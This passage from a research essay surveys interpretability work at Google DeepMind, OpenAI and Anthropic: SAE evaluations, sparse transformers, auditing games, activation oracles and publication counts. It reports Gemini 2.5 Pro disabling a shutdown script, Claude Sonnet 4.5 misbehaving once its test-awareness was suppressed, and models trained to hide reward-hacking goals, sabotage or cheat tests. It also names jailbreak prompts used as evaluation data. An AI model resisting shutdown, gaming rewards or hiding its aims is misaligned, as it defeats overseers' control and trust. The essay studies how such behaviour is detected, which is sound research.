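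Unlike in the basic SAE, a feature above its threshold keeps its full strength, because the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. Training uses an approximate gradient to learn the thresholds.

Lieberum and colleagues released the SAEs because few researchers outside industry could afford to train such a collection, and because much of the earlier work on larger models had used proprietary models that outsiders couldn't study. They listed testing the method itself among the problems they hoped others would take up. Outside researchers did test it, and some of their results were unfavorable.

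### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, SAEs should already make possible something that simpler methods couldn't do. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Other prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

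Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team expected SAEs to have an advantage under difficult conditions, in this case when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. They therefore changed several things at once between training and the final test:

| | Training | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of prompts | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, internal chat data |
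| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play, a "cocky genius" character, a computer-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Innocent requests | Count the words, ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals, find synonyms |

There were 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 shifted ones. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. The chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. A probe that used the best single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. The team had predicted the opposite.

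Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on chats to make the comparison fairer. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original SAEs, these probes scored 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for prompts like those in the probes' training data, but 0.048 lower for prompts from a different distribution. The SAEs had evidently discarded some information that helps a probe generalize to new data.

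Smith and colleagues couldn't determine why. The SAEs may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, a problem that better training might fix. Or the model may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case an SAE could work as designed and still be unsuited to the task.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to SAEs, because the baseline scored 0.999 and left almost no room for improvement. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks. But the correction doesn't explain why the SAE probes performed badly under the shift, since they used the same cleaned data.

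### The decision to give SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also relied on negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, from AxBench on steering, and from another group on making models forget dangerous knowledge. No single failure was conclusive, because SAEs might have suited other tasks better. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes should have been easier to find. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it.

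The team still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets, and considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging improvement. The March post also included the team's own fix for features that were active on a large share of tokens, which were often hard to interpret. A penalty on the number of active features had allowed them, because it is the same for two features that are each active on 10 per cent of tokens as for one that is active on 20 per cent and one that never is. The team added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency. In the example, the squares add up to 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so training now favours the first. This removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

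The usual interpretability score can hide such features because it gives every feature equal weight. Suppose 9,900 features are clear but hardly ever active, and 100 are obscure and nearly always active. The SAE would score well because 99 per cent of its features are clear, even though the obscure ones account for most of the activity. Smith and colleagues recommended also calculating a score that weights each feature by how often it is active, which would be low for an SAE like this one.

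### Pragmatic interpretability

By mid-2025, Nanda's doubts extended well beyond SAEs. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on problems it considered critical to making AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well.

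In the new approach, a researcher picks an important goal for future models and then a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that indicates progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden aims in a powerful AI, one group can train a model to have a hidden aim and another can try to find it. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, linear probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something new only if those fail. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but the DeepMind team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm any insight gained.

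The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers steered it away from recognising them, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the work that had gone into them. The DeepMind team thinks it unlikely that steering itself caused some of the misbehaviour, but says researchers must check whether it might have.

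Its own example needed no access to activations. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

The team gave several reasons for the change. Current models behave in ways that earlier ones didn't, so researchers can now study problems that used to be hypothetical. Progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed them. SAEs still left large errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables a component, which obscures what that component does. They also think AGI could arrive within two to five years, so they particularly value research that would be useful within that time.

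Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, create another difficulty. In its companion piece, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind's team estimates that a model with 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps per token, or about 100,000 over a chain of 1,000 tokens. A circuit found by patching a single run explains only a small part of that computation. Changing one sentence in the chain may also change everything after it, which makes the original and altered runs hard to compare.

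The team also said it had made a significant tactical error in 2024 by judging SAEs mostly on reconstruction and sparsity. It learned much more once it tried them on proxy tasks. SAEBench had criticized the field's usual scores on much the same grounds.

The companion piece recommends research on why models misbehave, low-compute monitors based on linear probes, reasoning models, and ways to use a model's internals to influence its training. It also recommends SAEs for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour. The team's position is therefore close to that of Peng and colleagues, who think SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody has specified yet.

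Google also kept releasing SAEs. Gemma Scope 2, which came out later that December, covers Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Like the original Gemma Scope, it includes some transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations. Work on a release this size probably began long before December, so it is weak evidence of renewed enthusiasm for SAEs. In 2026 Nanda and Conmy advised the study by Kempf and colleagues, which showed that a simple language-model method could compete with SAEs at describing differences between chatbots. That project follows the December advice closely, but it doesn't show whether the team as a whole has changed its view of SAEs again.

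### Criticism from inside the company

Google DeepMind's researchers published damaging results about their own method, said that the wider field had over-invested in it, and changed what they worked on. The neglect claim implies that a company would avoid doing this. The December post also included some unflattering details about Google's products, such as transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training that contained signs of what the team called frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a general policy of suppressing bad news, although DeepMind had reportedly tightened its review of papers by April 2025.

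The case is a weaker test than it first appears, because Google had fairly little to lose by publishing. SAEs were a research tool, not a product. They were also at least as closely associated with Anthropic, whose 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* had helped to make them popular, so the criticism applied to a rival's research programme as well. A company that had told a regulator its model was safe based on SAE findings would have had much more to lose.

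Outsiders also deserve some of the credit. The March post cites AxBench and the study of 113 probing tasks, which had both come out shortly before. In its December post, the team thanked several people who had made similar points earlier, including Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench. Joshua Engels, one of the December post's eight authors, had worked on the probing study at MIT. One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, noting that "Most people pivot quietly", but argued that the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

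### Who is left to pursue full understanding

The change of direction also gives some support to the claim of neglect, because a large industrial team has moved away from a long-term goal and urged researchers in universities and companies to do the same. The team has some influence over what newcomers work on, since many of the projects it describes came from junior researchers it supervised through MATS. If outside researchers follow its advice, they may not make up for the work the company has dropped.

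In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team agrees that some of the field should pursue basic science but reports internal disagreement about how much. It thinks curiosity-driven work is too common relative to its value, because researchers enjoy it. But the team finds it "pretty hard to tell" whether full reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. Anyone who says the work is neglected faces the same difficulty, because neither side has good evidence about what one more researcher would achieve.

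The advice is particularly discouraging for developmental interpretability. The team holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because these models may have quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. Most experiments that use singular learning theory have been on such models. The team says it would be delighted if the theory produced a method that verifiably worked, however complicated. This is consistent with the earlier prediction that companies will let others develop the theory and adopt it once it yields a useful tool.

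In the appendix, the team's members respond to the question of whether they need to prove themselves useful to Google. They say that they have a lot of autonomy and simply think this is the best approach, and that several people outside AI companies have argued for something similar. The reasons they give are mostly about urgency, which fits Irving's account of how pressing safety work displaces slower research. Commercial incentives could still matter even if they don't affect anyone's motives, because a company may be more willing to keep funding a team whose methods it can use.

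Critics have two main worries about the approach itself. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods need extra resources and must compete on task performance with methods that never look inside the model. The research that survives this competition may not be the research that produces the most understanding. A commenter on the December post worried that methods that succeed on today's models may fail on smarter ones. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. A more capable model might recognise the trick, so the commenter wanted more tests on models that researchers had deliberately made aware of it. Nanda's team accepts such models for testing a specific prediction but prefers real behaviour where a good example exists, as it did with Claude.

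It is unclear how many people have followed the team. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability, not far above its estimate of 10 to 50 for developmental interpretability. The pragmatic category is loose, and its list of names includes the philosopher David Chalmers. Not all frontier lab researchers have given up on the older goal of full understanding. Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of it within a week of the December post.

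## Unusual interpretability bets at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2025, OpenAI published research aimed at fully reverse-engineering neural networks, a few weeks before Google DeepMind's team gave up on that goal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models that are much easier to reverse-engineer than ordinary ones, but far more expensive to train and run.

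### Networks with most connections removed

In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and researchers try to untangle the result after training. Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the tangle during training by removing most of the connections. Their models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights (the parameters that connect parts of the network) in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still computes a gradient for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again. The network starts dense and loses connections gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

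The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits consist of very small parts, called nodes, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Pruning gives each node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replaces its activation $x_i$ with

$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar x_i,$$

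where $m_i$ is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training data. A node with $m_i = 0$ therefore carries no information about the current input. The procedure adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i,$$

which penalises both mistakes and large circuits. Counting nodes, like counting features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), gives no useful gradient, so Gao and colleagues use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the abrupt step from 0 to 1. They usually accept the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

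### How a model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching these marks has 12 nodes joined by nine connections.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0. The head's attention to the mark is then

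$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 9} \approx 0.98,$$

so it copies almost the whole signal about the type of mark to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching one.

The team also tested its understanding of a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, on new inputs. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. With ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the average for the short list with one bracket. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability.

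This is better evidence than a circuit's score on the task used to find it, since many wrong circuits could also score well on that task. Gao and colleagues also showed that deleting the circuits' nodes badly damaged performance on the tasks. However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### The cost, and why OpenAI paid it

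Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing more connections from a model of fixed size makes its circuits even smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, because each neuron has fewer connections and the weights can be arranged in more ways during training.

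Making sparse models larger may not make them both capable and easy to understand, because the team struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues think such sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described scale and compute as obstacles.

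*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why OpenAI funds this work, which it calls "a very ambitious bet". Reading a model's written reasoning is useful now, but the company thinks this may stop working and considers it brittle to rely on it entirely. Mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful but could give a more complete explanation with fewer assumptions.

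The researchers also see two ways the work could help with models that people actually use. They could build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for arrangements that recur in dense models. Or they could train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In a first test of the bridges, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A bridged model covering only a narrow subject, such as deception, would need less compute than one covering everything.

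In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that sparse weights come at "a terrible cost", which he accepts because they make the circuits so clean.

None of this seems likely to give OpenAI a product soon, so the project is good evidence that a frontier lab will fund interpretability without an early commercial return. It is weaker evidence about how much a lab will fund, because the paper has six authors, all at OpenAI, and the models are tiny by the company's standards.

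### Outside tests of the sparse models

OpenAI released the models and their circuits, and other researchers soon tested the approach. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had warned that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of whether circuits reflect those computations. Drori did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and one of the two mentors was Nick Turner of Anthropic's interpretability team.

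Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights can be understood without first choosing a task to study. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first restoration removed at least 75 per cent of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the weight, and the second removed at most 25 per cent.

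In OpenAI's model, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights reliably passed on text that the language model hadn't seen. The fairest comparison is between Drori's sparse model, which scored 9.6 per cent, and a dense model with the same architecture and training text, which scored 1.5 per cent. Sparsity evidently helps, but most of the non-zero weights failed even in OpenAI's model. A rule that predicts when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

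### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, defends "ambitious" interpretability partly by comparing it to using a debugger. A programmer can find a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little, and the results together may give a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a full understanding of a network to help most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be scheming.

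He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models. Developers who know only that a safety method has worked so far may get no warning before it fails. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of telling whether it will still work on the next system. This argument directly answers Google DeepMind's preference for methods that prove useful on current models.

DeepMind's team had also argued that researchers need measurable progress, and Gao replies that ambitious work is making such progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for completing names used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. He says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models built to be easy to explain. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers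 can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve. But he says few people want to write papers about results that pass stricter tests, because these often look no more impressive than older results. This incentive problem among researchers would exist even without AI companies.

One critic doubts that the goal is coherent. Nobody can keep every detail of a large network in mind, and answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the critic sees little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. The critic still likes most of the projects Gao favours and wants them to continue, so the two disagree more about the goal than about which projects to pursue.

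### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could find a goal it had deliberately hidden in a model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the company taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases in the reward models that score its replies, such as higher scores for any recipe that includes chocolate. It trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

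Interpretability may not explain why three of the four teams succeeded. Researchers did use SAEs to find features that were active when the model was pursuing its hidden goal, but the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, which the fourth team lacked, and the data described the biases. Marks, one of the game's lead researchers, later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks through the training data by meaning, was a good baseline. He took this mainly as a sign that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. Searching the data is always an option for the company that trained the model, but not for an outside auditor who has only the weights.

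Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents, which start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, rising to 42 per cent when another layer of the system combined the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on other models.

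At first, outsiders couldn't use the model. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Simple methods that used only the model's replies failed to uncover its goal. An ordinary SAE contained a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places or recommended films, two of the planted biases. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody tested whether an auditor who noticed the feature would have worked out the goal.

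### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026 with a much larger public set of 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, which include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The set covers every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and succeeded if any was right.

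With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the model's internals. A second language model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often falsely reported faults, which misled the agent.

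One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. SAEs raised the agent's successful runs on this model from one in 16 to eight, and three other tools raised them to 14 or 15. The interpretability tools also helped on average with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, the agent did worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

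The agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have made better use of the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

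*AuditBench* is a public benchmark with known answers, largely from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and it makes a family of techniques that Anthropic popularised look weak. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that companies will keep such tests private or choose ones that flatter their tools. The project also drew on people from elsewhere, including Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs and lists Anthropic as his affiliation on the paper. Anthropic continued this kind of testing in 2026, when it trained three models to sabotage the company during internal use for another blind auditing game.

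### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation vector $v$ at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt by changing the oracle's own activations $h$ there to

$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

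The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as $h$, so the oracle can handle vectors of any size. The oracles' training data had about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and predictions of the words before or after it.

The oracles were then tested on extracting information from models they hadn't trained on. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best interpretability methods on all four tasks, and the best methods of any kind on three. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours of graphics processor time, a tiny fraction of the compute used for Gemma Scope.

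But an oracle's answers are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, without revealing anything about the model's thinking. Testing oracles on secrets that never appear in the text partly guards against this. On *AuditBench*, oracles were one of the two strongest interpretability tools, but they did worse than the best tools that use only the target model's outputs.

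Four of the 11 people who worked on the oracles were at Anthropic, including Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study of SAE probes on 113 tasks. The others were at universities, MATS and the nonprofit Truthful AI.

### Circuits Updates in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes short notes called *Circuits Updates*, which it asks readers to treat like preliminary results from a lab meeting. The May 2026 note (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) is rather critical of the usual way to label features. It describes two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mostly fed into later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the team suppressed it and asked the model for the code for green, the model gave the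 code for blue.

The team then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out the feature that mattered from three to five similar ones. They scored each ranking from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that most activated each feature, which are what researchers normally look at. Adding a list of the later features that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381. The test covered only ten groups of features, but the first score suggests that standard labels do little to distinguish similar features.

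The June note comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. An ordinary SAE lists the active features for every token, so a 500-token reply with 50 features active at a time yields 25,000 entries. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over each conversation turn before training the SAE, so the same reply would yield 50. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the strongest ordinary features were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model picked the new features as the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. The new features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74 per cent, against 95 for ordinary features), since ordinary features often record exact words.

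These were the only two Circuits Updates in the first half of 2026, compared with seven in 2025, but the team also published longer work, not all of it on SAEs. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the team's feed, lists 2026 papers on emotion concepts that influence Claude's outputs, a tool for visualising attention heads, and a method that trains Claude to translate its internal state into words.

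### Training dynamics after 2022

Far fewer titles in that feed are about how networks change during training, although Anthropic's 2022 papers on induction heads and superposition helped inspire developmental interpretability. A January 2023 paper extended the work on superposition to memorisation and double descent, in which a model's performance on new data gets worse and then improves. Anthropic researchers also published a study of influence functions in large language models that year. Since late 2024 the team has released notes on model diffing, which compares related models, such as a model before and after further training. Diffing can show what a stage of training changed, but it doesn't track the change as it happens.

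None of the titles up to July 2026 mentions singular learning theory (SLT) or the local learning coefficient. This is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use them, because titles rarely name a paper's tools, the feed covers only one of the company's teams, and a lab could use them to monitor its training runs without publishing anything. Gao, at OpenAI, lists SLT among the approaches that excite him, as a possible explanation of how models generalise. But his team's sparse models came from a different idea, and the paper on them measures progress by the size of circuits in finished networks.

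## Counting papers, researchers and money by affiliation

The cases so far show that lab researchers sometimes do unprofitable or self-critical interpretability work, but not how often. Counts of papers, staff and money could help answer that, although the answer depends on how collaborations between companies and outsiders are counted.

### Eighty company papers

Delaney and Guest counted company research so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand, and used a program to find preprints with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the single category that fitted best. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24 per cent of the papers, second to work on better ways of using human feedback, which made up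 39 per cent.

They give two figures for the number of interpretability papers. A heading gives 19, which matches the 24 per cent, but the text below it says that Anthropic produced 12 out of 17. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which excluded some papers because of a coding error.

Arthur Conmy, then at Google DeepMind, raised a larger problem in comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post that shared the results. He wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he thought comparable to the Anthropic updates in the data, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition.

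Delaney replied that most of these papers were missing because their titles lacked the search terms and the company's website didn't link to them. He didn't want to add them by hand, since that would treat the companies inconsistently. He had counted Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic described them as papers on its website, and he accepted that DeepMind might use the word more strictly.

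If Anthropic produced 12 of 17 papers, the other two companies produced five between them. Conmy's seven additions would raise their total to 12, level with Anthropic. Delaney and Guest had suggested that company work on interpretability might mostly reflect Anthropic's particular history. That looks less likely if the work is more evenly spread. However, nobody in the exchange searched as carefully for missing Anthropic or OpenAI papers.

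### Companies compared with universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (the three frontier labs, Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability.

Most of the analysis divides each paper among institutions according to its authors' affiliations. If two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This adjustment reduces the universities' count of safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255, so the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1 to 1.7 to 1. The universities lose more, presumably because their papers have more co-authors from institutions outside the sample.

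In the adjusted figures, safety and reliability papers make up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI research and 12 per cent of the universities'. This counts against the view that companies neglect safety research as a whole, but it can't show whether they neglect parts of interpretability, because Strauss and colleagues put all interpretability and transparency work in one category. That category covers any method of explaining a model's behaviour or clarifying its decisions. The companies' lead in citations came mainly from two other categories, alignment and testing.

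Citation totals are a fragile measure because a handful of papers can dominate them. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. OpenAI had 17,709 citations for all its generative AI research, but the data seem to omit one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 more.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the research-tracking project ETO, ranks organisations by number of safety articles instead. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. When ETO counted only highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first. A company can therefore lead in total citations while a university has more highly cited papers.

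### Who gets credit for a conference paper

A tracker published in July 2026 covers far more papers, all 55,794 accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers and 657 of those (28 per cent) as interpretability, the largest of 17 subfields.

Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers by the tracker's count, fewer than the MATS training programme (48) or the Canadian institute Mila (46). But Google DeepMind appears as an affiliation on 107 papers, more than any other organisation, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. A company counts as leading a paper only if its own researchers led the work, so a university paper with one DeepMind co-author adds to the 107 but not to the 42. MATS can count as leading a paper that mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

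SAEBench is a good example of how much the rule matters. One of its 15 authors listed Anthropic, and three others with ties to Google DeepMind listed no affiliation. Assuming neither company put the paper on its website, the rules would give these credits:

| Counting rule | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, had the three listed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author at the company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
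| Share of authors | 0.07 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Organisation that led the work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any author at the company | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of these is obviously the right number for a project that lab researchers supervised but independent researchers mostly carried out. The same is true for the study of SAE probes on 113 tasks, whose senior author was Neel Nanda. Counting papers by lead organisation will tend to understate DeepMind's part in critical work on SAEs, because so much of that work was done through MATS. Counting every paper with a DeepMind co-author can overstate it, because some co-authors may only have given advice.

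The tracker also misses research that never reaches a conference. It found only nine papers on AI control and five on model organisms in nearly eight years, although companies have deployed control techniques and Anthropic has run many model organism experiments. Much of Anthropic's interpretability research appears on its own website, so the company's 51 papers are probably a poor guide to its output. The classifier separates explainable AI from safety, so the count of 657 leaves out some interpretability papers.

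### A rough count of the three directions

None of these counts has a category for singular learning theory (SLT), benchmarks of interpretability methods or critiques. Strauss and colleagues give each paper one label and define testing to include benchmarks, so MIB could be counted under testing instead of interpretability. They also require at least one author from the 11 institutions and a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, which excludes much of the work by Timaeus and its collaborators. In the conference tracker, a mathematical paper on SLT that never mentions safety could be counted under general capabilities.

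The tracker's data are public, so somebody could search its abstracts for terms such as "learning coefficient" and check the results by hand. A smaller estimate is possible from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which lists papers and posts by title. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, there were 202 outputs in 14 areas of interpretability, counting a few of them twice. Sorting the titles by hand gives roughly this:

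| Type of work | Outputs | Share of 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses SLT or its tools | 11 | 5% |
| Benchmarks or compares interpretability methods | 8 | 4% |
| Mainly reports or argues for a weakness in a method | 5 | 2% |
| Everything else | 178 | 88% |

The SLT figure includes six outputs from the review's developmental interpretability category, three from data attribution, one from reverse engineering and one from the geometry of representations. The developmental category has a similar total, 14, but it is a poor measure of SLT work because eight of its outputs don't use SLT and nearly half of the SLT outputs are in other categories.

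Of the eight benchmarks and comparisons, three are on SAEs, three are on lie or deception detectors, one is on data attribution, and the other is MIB. One of the lie detector studies came from Anthropic. All five critiques are about SAEs.

These classifications are judgements from titles, and another reader could easily classify several papers differently. The figure for critiques is probably too low, because the review lists critiques separately from outputs. It lists five critiques under SAEs and related methods, including Google DeepMind's negative results and an earlier version of Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers. Most of the five aren't among that category's 44 outputs.

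The SLT share is more likely to be too high than too low. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* says that the team collected all the papers of about 120 AI safety researchers, posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and preprints that mention terms such as "AI safety". SLT researchers are active in that community, whereas many academics who work on interpretability never use those terms.

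A direction this small is also hard to find in a sample of company papers, even if companies aren't avoiding it. Suppose companies chose SLT as often as the review's list suggests, for 11 interpretability papers in every 202. The chance that 19 company papers would include none on SLT is

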